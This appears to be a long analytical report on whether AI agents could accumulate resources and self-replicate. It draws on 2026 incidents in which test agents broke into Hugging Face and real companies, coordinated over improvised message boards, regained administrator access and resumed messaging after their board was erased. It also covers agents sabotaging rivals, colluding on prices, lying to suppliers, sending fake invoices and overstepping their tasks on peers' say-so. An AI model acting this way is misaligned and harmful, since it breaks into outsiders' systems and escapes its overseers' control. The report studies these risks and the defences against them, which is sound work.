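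The basic counts are more reliable. In a random sample of 100 messages, the investigators' AI assistants traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. Agents falsified entries in at least 96 of the records, but every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

Agents do not need a common test to form a shared channel. In May, during training, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the same software service asking whether any other agent had it. Others soon found such notes and added their own requests. In late June, an agent noticed that agents with different tasks were using the service as a bulletin board and trying to help one another. However, the largest break-ins all came from agents taking cybersecurity tests. Those agents faced a common obstacle and had the skills to attack it.

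### How agents took on one another's aims

Many agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted this but added "task impossible, peers doing it" and continued. Another paused before running unauthorized code on the company's systems, because its instructions covered only the test's target. A different agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a deadline of six minutes. The agent that had paused treated this as permission, although the other had no authority to give it.

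OpenAI describes a few agents that called the activity unethical and left, and some that acted to stop the transfer of private data. The group also held back once, when one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person). But one agent's refusal seldom slowed the others, because another agent could take over its part. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

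Anthropic also found that copies of one model tend to make the same choices, which makes the rush to join look less surprising. When 30 agents started building a game together, 18 independently chose the same name for their part of the project. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one model in similar circumstances, so their hundreds of decisions to join were not independent. A population of different models with different owners might have split. But if most networked agents run on a few popular models, many agents are likely to repeat a bad decision made by one.

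It is also uncertain how far this behavior extends to agents in ordinary use. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and scaffold of OpenAI's public products. A hundredfold drop would reduce 700 attackers to seven. There might be even fewer, since so few agents might never find one another, but running a hundred times as many agents would offset the drop.

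### What outlasted the agents

The agents that stopped together on July 12 included all eleven that the investigators' AI assistants had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity fell partly because these agents had stopped and partly because the attack had uncovered little about the scorer in Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. If the incident had ended there, it would support the view that agents stop acquiring resources when their task ends.

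Agents also obtained access that a different model was able to use after their runs were shut down. On July 13, they turned back to OpenAI's own software service and obtained administrator credentials. On July 19, agents in a separate test found material that the earlier ones had left in the service and used it to regain administrator access. These later agents ran on a different internal model, with different final training. They then gained administrator control of a research cluster and reached credentials for OpenAI's cloud services.

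Agents also resumed messaging after an attempt to remove their message board. OpenAI had replaced the software service on July 6, which erased an earlier board. About 20 hours after the first of the new runs began, agents were exchanging messages again by another method. No old notes remained, but their model had been trained while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of such channels. In Lewontin's terms, the agents inherited both habits in the model's weights and material left in shared storage, and erasing the storage removed only the material.

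Smaller practices spread through the board as agents copied each other. On July 9 an agent created a personal mailbox, where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and its mailbox began receiving messages. Eight hours after that, a third mailbox appeared, and within minutes an agent inspected it and decided to follow the convention. By July 13, agents had used mailboxes for more than 19,000 messages. Another convention, which let agents prove who had written a message, spread to agents that found the board after July 13.

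Mailboxes spread because they saved agents from reading an enormous list of messages. This is a small example of cultural selection, because agents' methods varied, they passed them on, and one had a clear advantage, although most of the copying was deliberate. It does not show selection for acquiring resources. That would require agents whose notes encouraged them to take more to leave more followers than other agents did, and five days in which everyone shared nearly everything was too short to reveal such a difference.

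OpenAI took some time to regain control, even though it owned the machines the models ran on. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board, but they advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Another alert on July 19 led to the shutdown. In the first hours of July 20, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. By July 23, OpenAI believed it had stopped everything running on that family of models, but on July 29, ten days after the July 19 alert, it found and shut down one more version, the last one known to be running.

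### Six runs in 141,006

The July incident prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests for similar behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model gained unauthorized access to the systems of a real organization, with three organizations affected in total. The true rate is uncertain because the search missed some runs that also had internet access. When Anthropic examined those in August, it found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

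These agents had less freedom to invent a goal than the OpenAI agents. Their instructions were to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four, the model eventually recognized that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

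Another run is more informative about growth, because in it Claude Mythos 5 used one gain to get another. Claude planted a harmful program where it expected the fictional company to pick it up. The program instead ran on 15 real computers, one of which belonged to a security firm that Claude had not known existed. Claude obtained the firm's credentials and used them to reach more of the firm's infrastructure. It also tried several ways to get money for a phone number, which it wanted in order to open an email account. All of them failed, and it then found an email provider that did not require a number.

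The attempt to get money is a clear example of an instrumental goal that nobody assigned. Claude stopped looking for money once it found a free alternative, which is the ordinary way for such a goal to end. Its difficulty with the phone number resembles models' failures at identity checks in RepliBench, and suggests that such simple requirements were still an obstacle in 2026.

In the last of the three incidents, a newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the system was real and stopped on its own. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign that more advanced models behave better, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own.

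METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR still knew of no egregious power-seeking outside artificial scenarios, which is fairly good evidence that agents seldom hoard resources for later use. It is weaker evidence against the kind of accumulation seen in July, when most of the agents were only trying to pass a test and access accumulated anyway.

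Agents from companies other than OpenAI have also improvised ways to communicate. Greenblatt cites a UK AI Security Institute incident report on unsanctioned behavior in cybersecurity tests as an example of such agents creating message boards. The behavior therefore does not depend entirely on how OpenAI trained one model.

In its report on training a model called ROME, Alibaba described an agent that diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. As with a mining botnet, the coins could fund growth only if a person or program spent them on more computing power.

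### When agents want incompatible things

The agents in July mostly cooperated. Anthropic also tested what happens when agents' jobs conflict. In each run, three copies of one Claude model had to convert the same program on a shared server, each to a different programming language. The copies started with no information about one another. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the test 120 times for each model.

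Every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised their own programs as someone else's. Some of these programs copied themselves. The instructions included nothing about copying or attacking, so this is one of the few pieces of evidence that agents create self-copying software without being told to.

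The programs that copied themselves were tools without a language model, so they were not copies of the agents and could not have carried on the agents' work. But worms have spread widely without that ability. If an agent's job ends and nobody removes such a program, it could outlive the conflict it was made for. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents cleaned up after themselves and asked a human to settle the disagreement.

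The outcome of the conflicts depended on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, although in some of them one agent had first locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle within four hours. Anthropic warns that more capable models are not automatically more cooperative, since they can also lock out their rivals faster.

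The most important feature of this test for accumulation is that the agents were fighting over one server. An agent that took control gained exactly what the others lost, so the total could not grow. Conflict might have had a different effect if the agents had been able to obtain more servers. An agent that keeps losing its work to a rival has a good reason to make extra copies on other machines, and its rival then has the same reason. The experiment makes it plausible that agents would come into conflict, but it could not test whether conflict would lead them to spread to other machines.

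Competition can also destroy the resource that agents compete for. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Each agent was trying to get a larger share, but together they limited their own gains, as the Slammer worm did by congesting the network it needed.

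Agents that can coordinate may instead gain at the expense of outsiders. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a simulated market where they sold the same goods and each tried to maximize its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings when they didn't. Unlike the sellers of *The Making of a Fly*, agents that collude this way could earn more if customers kept buying. But their profits would rise only once unless they could use the extra money to enter more markets.

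### What ended each case

| Case | What agents gained | Whether gains led to further gains | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 10–13 | Credentials, 41 servers, some private data | Yes, for about three days | Most runs stopped, then Hugging Face shut out the rest |
| OpenAI's own systems, July 13–19 | Administrator control of a research cluster | Yes, including from what earlier agents had left | OpenAI stopped the tests and rebuilt its systems |
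| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | One company's credentials and database access | Only within that company | The runs ended |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | A security firm's credentials | Yes, they opened more of the firm's systems | The run ended |
| Anthropic's research model, one run | Access to one company's application | No sustained growth | The agent stopped itself |
| Three agents with conflicting jobs | Control of one shared server | No, each gain was another agent's loss | Force, surrender, a truce or the time limit |

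## Whether such growth could pay for itself and survive countermeasures

OpenAI paid for the computing behind the July attack, so the agents never had to earn anything to keep running. A population without a sponsor would have to earn money or take computing power from other people, and do it faster than defenders removed its members. In 2026, AI agents earned well in a simulated business but lost money in most tests with real customers. Defenders can slow such a population, though many of their methods take a long time to work.

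### The accounts of a population that pays its way

Suppose each copy of an agent earns an income, pays its own running cost, and spends whatever is left on new copies. The population then grows each week by

(income − running cost) / cost of a new copy − share of copies lost

In an invented example, each copy of an agent earns $120 a week and costs $100 to run, a new copy costs $200 to set up, and 5 percent of copies disappear each week. The $20 left over buys a tenth of a new copy, so the population grows by 10 − 5 = 5 percent a week and doubles in about 14 weeks. If income drops to $105, the surplus buys only a fortieth of a copy, and the population shrinks by 2.5 percent a week. The break-even income is $110, because replacing the copies that disappear costs $10 a week per existing copy.

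The same figures give a reproduction number, the average number of new copies each copy can pay for. A copy with a 5 percent chance of disappearing each week lasts 20 weeks on average. If it earns $120 a week, it saves $400 in that time, enough for two new copies. If it earns $105 a week, it saves $100, enough for half a copy.

Income per copy would probably fall as the population grew, because copies selling the same service would compete for the same customers. In the example, growth would stop once competition had pushed income per copy down to $110. Customer demand limits a population that funds itself, much as the number of vulnerable machines limits a worm.

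A copy on a stolen machine costs little or nothing to run, and setting up another may cost no money at all, so the population can grow without income. But losses are probably higher, because owners can take their machines back. Suppose each copy on a stolen machine sets up one more every four weeks, a gain of 25 percent a week. If owners recover 20 percent of the machines each week, the population grows by 5 percent a week, as fast as the paying one, but it shrinks by 5 percent a week if they recover 30 percent.

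### Earnings in a simulated shop

The most favorable figures for income come from a simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as possible. The score is the bank balance at the end. The model has to find suppliers, bargain with them by email, set prices and deal with refunds. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and reliable ones can go out of business.

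OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol was close behind at $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites an estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, so the best model earned roughly a quarter of that.

Incoherence over long tasks no longer stops the best models from running a simple business, at least in simulation, which weakens one argument against self-funding. In the original 2025 version of the simulation, even capable models could fail catastrophically over a long run. Andon Labs reports that the leading models now use their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year, with no sign of declining performance over a run of 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

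The models also earned far more than they cost to run. Andon Labs puts the fees for a simulated year at $810 for Astra and $104 for Sol. Astra's gain of about $15,015 comes to $289 a week, against about $16 a week in fees. If another such business cost $500 to start, Astra could pay for more than half of one each week:

($289 − $16) / $500 ≈ 55 percent

Before losses, the number of businesses would double in less than two weeks.

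That figure is much too high for the real world, because each new business would need its own machine in a good location, with its own customers. In a version of the test where three agents ran machines at the same location, Sol's average fell to $10,530. The averages cover only six solo runs and four shared games, but all three models earned less when they competed.

Some of the agents also lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its old distributor's prices were about a fifth lower than what it had really paid. Real suppliers might check such a claim or refuse to deal with the agent again.

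A generally stronger model does not always earn more. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in a test of running a vending machine, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model had recognized the test and remembered details from the paper describing it. It suspected a trap when a supplier closed, and placed such small orders that it missed wholesale prices. Its low score may therefore reflect how it behaves in tests more than how well it could run a shop.

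### Earnings from real customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put an agent in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The first version lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic concluded it would not hire the agent. In the second phase, newer models had better tools and had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

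But people still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and got the agent out of trouble with customers. The agent also had to check with a person before each purchase. Adding a manager agent built on the same model helped little. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. A network of similar agents may likewise fail to correct a bad business habit they all share.

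A harder test began on November 30, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes how three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. The rules required easy refunds and banned unsolicited sales messages. All 15 businesses lost money, as the results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* show:

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
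|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Claude's five businesses brought in $698 from sales, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), and lost $1,013 in total. They must therefore have spent about $1,711 and recovered 41 cents of each dollar. That makes k about 0.41 in the earlier arithmetic of loops, well below the 1 that an agent needs to keep going. The test lasted only 77 hours, though, and many sound businesses spend money on advertising before customers arrive.

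Astra came first while making little effort to earn money. 新智元 reports that the agent calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, and that the organizers attributed this to pessimism more than data. Whatever the reason, Astra judged that money was not worth seeking even though it was the only objective, which is a small real example of Gallow's point that resources can be useful to have but not worth trying to get.

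Results look worse in tests that count the cost of running the model. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent ran an existing phone app for 24 hours and brought in no new revenue. It lost $447 in total, of which $99.50 was cash and most of the rest was presumably the cost of the model. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) then gave seven agents $300 and a computer each for 72 hours. Together they earned nothing, spent about $360 on purchases, and used about $2,800 worth of model time. The model time came to $400 per agent in three days, or more than $900 a week, even though almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the test.

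The seven agents had orders to make as much money as possible, and some ignored the law and good manners. One sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had not done. The researchers voided the invoices immediately, so the test does not show whether anyone would have paid. The test is better evidence of what agents can earn honestly than of what they could earn through crime.

An agent might instead sell its labor. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Agents could still find paid work, since customers may accept lower quality from a cheap service than an employer does from its staff, but the result suggests that they would need people to check or finish some of what they sell.

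The best-known AI fortune came from human attention. Truth Terminal, an AI account on X, became famous in 2024 after the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin and somebody else created a cryptocurrency inspired by its posts. Enthusiasts sent it coins, and buyers pushed up the coins' price until its holdings were worth millions. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, looked after the account throughout. Attention can make an AI agent rich quickly, but it is an unreliable source of income for a large population of agents, because a thousand similar accounts would not each attract the same crowd.

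### METR's estimate and what has changed since

In November 2024, METR analyzed what it called rogue replication, in which AI agents that nobody controls earn money, obtain computing power and make more copies of themselves. It found no decisive barrier to the agents reaching a very large population, perhaps one able to do the work of thousands or millions of people. It also doubted that authorities could stop most of the copies if the agents were competent at evading shutdown.

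METR nonetheless chose not to prioritize this threat, though it thought some of the abilities involved were worth testing. Even if a process faces no decisive barrier, it may require so many separate successes that other dangers deserve attention first.

Evidence from 2026 has strengthened METR's case about copying. In 2024, agents that could install themselves on unfamiliar machines were largely hypothetical, but several models have since done this in tests. Some of these models are free to download, so a population of agents can now start without a theft from an AI company. One of them, GLM-5.2, completed every step of Anthropic's replication test, which covers much of the work of copying. It also made a profit running a simulated business, placing sixth in Andon Labs' September table with $8,314.

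Income remains the weaker part of the argument. METR relied on crime rather than honest trade, and calculated that a 5 percent share of one existing type of email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The calculation shows that the market is large enough to support many agents, but none of the business tests shows that agents could win and keep such a share, and human criminals with the same models would compete for it.

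Computing power now looks like less of a constraint in one respect, since Zhou and Freeman ran a model across cheap household devices. But a population of agents would need far better machines to do the work of thousands of people, and somebody would normally be paying for those machines.

### What defenders can change

Defenders can reverse growth without finding every copy. In the example of the paying population, raising weekly losses from 5 percent to a little over 10 percent would be enough. That means removing just over 100 copies a week from a population of 1,000, or more than 100,000 a week from a population of a million.

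Limited staff would restrict how many copies defenders can remove. Suppose they can remove 500 a week, however many exist, and the population would otherwise grow by 10 percent a week. A population below 5,000 shrinks at an increasing rate, while a larger one keeps growing despite the removals. A few weeks of delay near that size could decide the outcome, although defenders might also recruit more people or automate the work.

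One ordinary measure against worms is patching, or installing repairs for known security flaws, which reduces the number of machines an agent can enter. Patching slowed the second outbreak of Code Red, but smaller organizations are slow to do it. Ortutay reports that schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to patch software and build defenses.

Separating networks limits how far one break-in can spread. If a company splits 33 machines into three groups of 11 with no route between them, an agent that enters one group can take at most 11 machines. The protection fails if one password opens all three groups. In July, the agents found an exposed credential that led them to many more.

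Revoking credentials shortens the time that stolen access remains useful. In the earlier example of agents that gain 20 passwords a week, replacing every password within a week would cut their stock from about 200 to no more than about 20. This is one of the few measures that work without first finding the agents.

Agents that use a company's model have a further weakness, because the company can cut them off. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, calls the need for models and computing "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The article also reports that Anthropic saw some attackers switch to open-source models after its safeguards stopped them from using Claude. Cutting off one company's model therefore may not stop a population of agents.

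If all of this fails, there are more drastic options. In 2025 Michael Vermeer of RAND, a US research organization, examined three global responses to a rogue AI system: a high-altitude nuclear explosion whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics, a shutdown of the internet, and specialized AI tools that would hunt the rogue system. He found serious limits to all three. The pulse and the shutdown would also do enormous harm to the people they were meant to protect. No government would use them against a few thousand unprofitable agents, which is when the growth would be easiest to stop, so they are a poor substitute for early detection.

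### Amodei's warning and the sceptics

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a swarm of agents might be able to seize "the entire internet" in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), using a botnet that would be hard to remove. The damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

Amodei bases a warning on the July attack, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their tasks and made sacrifices for the group, but did little economic damage. A swarm with the same faults and much greater ability could do far more damage, and AI has been improving faster since the summer because it now helps to build its successors. Amodei is warning about what a swarm might be able to do if developers do not correct those faults, not predicting that one will take over the internet.

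Several security experts told Sabin they found the idea hard to believe. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify pointed out that the internet is made up of many different networks and technologies, so no single takeover would reach all of it. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that nobody had explained the steps needed to make the concept a reality. The July agents had also run without some of their usual safeguards.

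Dhamani's objection is convincing against "the entire internet", but a swarm could do great damage with much less. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents need only compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Ortutay recalls that a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals in 2024. But this kind of damage does not require growth, since one bad update can stop thousands of computers without giving anyone the means to take over more.

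John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay that today's strongest models need massive data centers and that few computers in the world could host them. He added that the fear would be more realistic with evidence that such models could replicate on other systems. By then, agents in the Palisade and Toronto experiments had set up working copies elsewhere, and Anthropic's own experiment followed in October. But those experiments used much smaller models for the copies, so they don't show that the strongest models could replicate this way.

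Cost is the most serious problem for a persistent swarm. If each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face used as much model time as the agents in Bottleneck Labs' test, the group would cost about $650,000 a week to run. A swarm without a sponsor would have to find that money, steal equivalent computing power, or use weaker models.

Amodei's argument depends on a more capable swarm solving this problem. Greater ability could improve every term in the growth formula by raising income, lowering the cost of each copy and reducing losses. The time limit is harder to support. Public evidence shows that AI agents are rapidly improving at breaking into systems and copying software, but not yet at earning enough to cover their costs or keeping control of machines after the owners object. The warning gives reasonable grounds for preparing now, but it is a weak estimate of when a self-sustaining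 swarm will exist.

### Earning and recovering without a lasting goal

Nearly all the evidence about earning comes from agents with a clear and lasting objective. In Vending-Bench 2, for example, the model's assigned goal is to maximize its bank balance over the whole year, and the scaffold provides notes and reminders. Agents without such an objective would probably do worse, because growth depends on how they use their profits as well as on how much they earn.

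In the example of the paying population, each copy spends its whole $20 surplus on new copies. If the agents' goals keep changing and half the surplus goes to projects that earn nothing, the population adds 5 percent a week instead of 10, which only replaces its losses. If two-thirds goes to such projects, the population shrinks. Agents with a stable goal of growing would double in number in 14 weeks on the same income.

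Natural selection could in principle correct this by favoring agents that reinvest, but only if some agents make a profit. All 15 real businesses lost money. The one that lost the least, $18, made no sales, so selection among them would have favored inactivity.

Agents without a lasting goal might do better at recovering from losses. Their main disadvantage is that nobody plans a response to defenders. Conficker slowly shrank after its author stopped responding to defenders, and Mozi maintained its size only because people kept connecting vulnerable devices.

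AI agents can adapt more than an abandoned worm can. After OpenAI erased their first message board, later agents soon found another way to exchange messages, although nobody had planned a replacement. A population of agents could therefore recover from some countermeasures as long as new tasks kept arriving. But this recovery relied on OpenAI to start and pay for the new agents.

Agents without stable goals are therefore most likely to last when somebody else pays for them. An owner who sees useful work may keep paying for an agent whose extra servers are a small part of the bill, as in the earlier example of agents that sell services to one another. Owners also replace these agents when they fail. Defenders would find them harder to remove than criminal agents, because each owner would have a reason to object.
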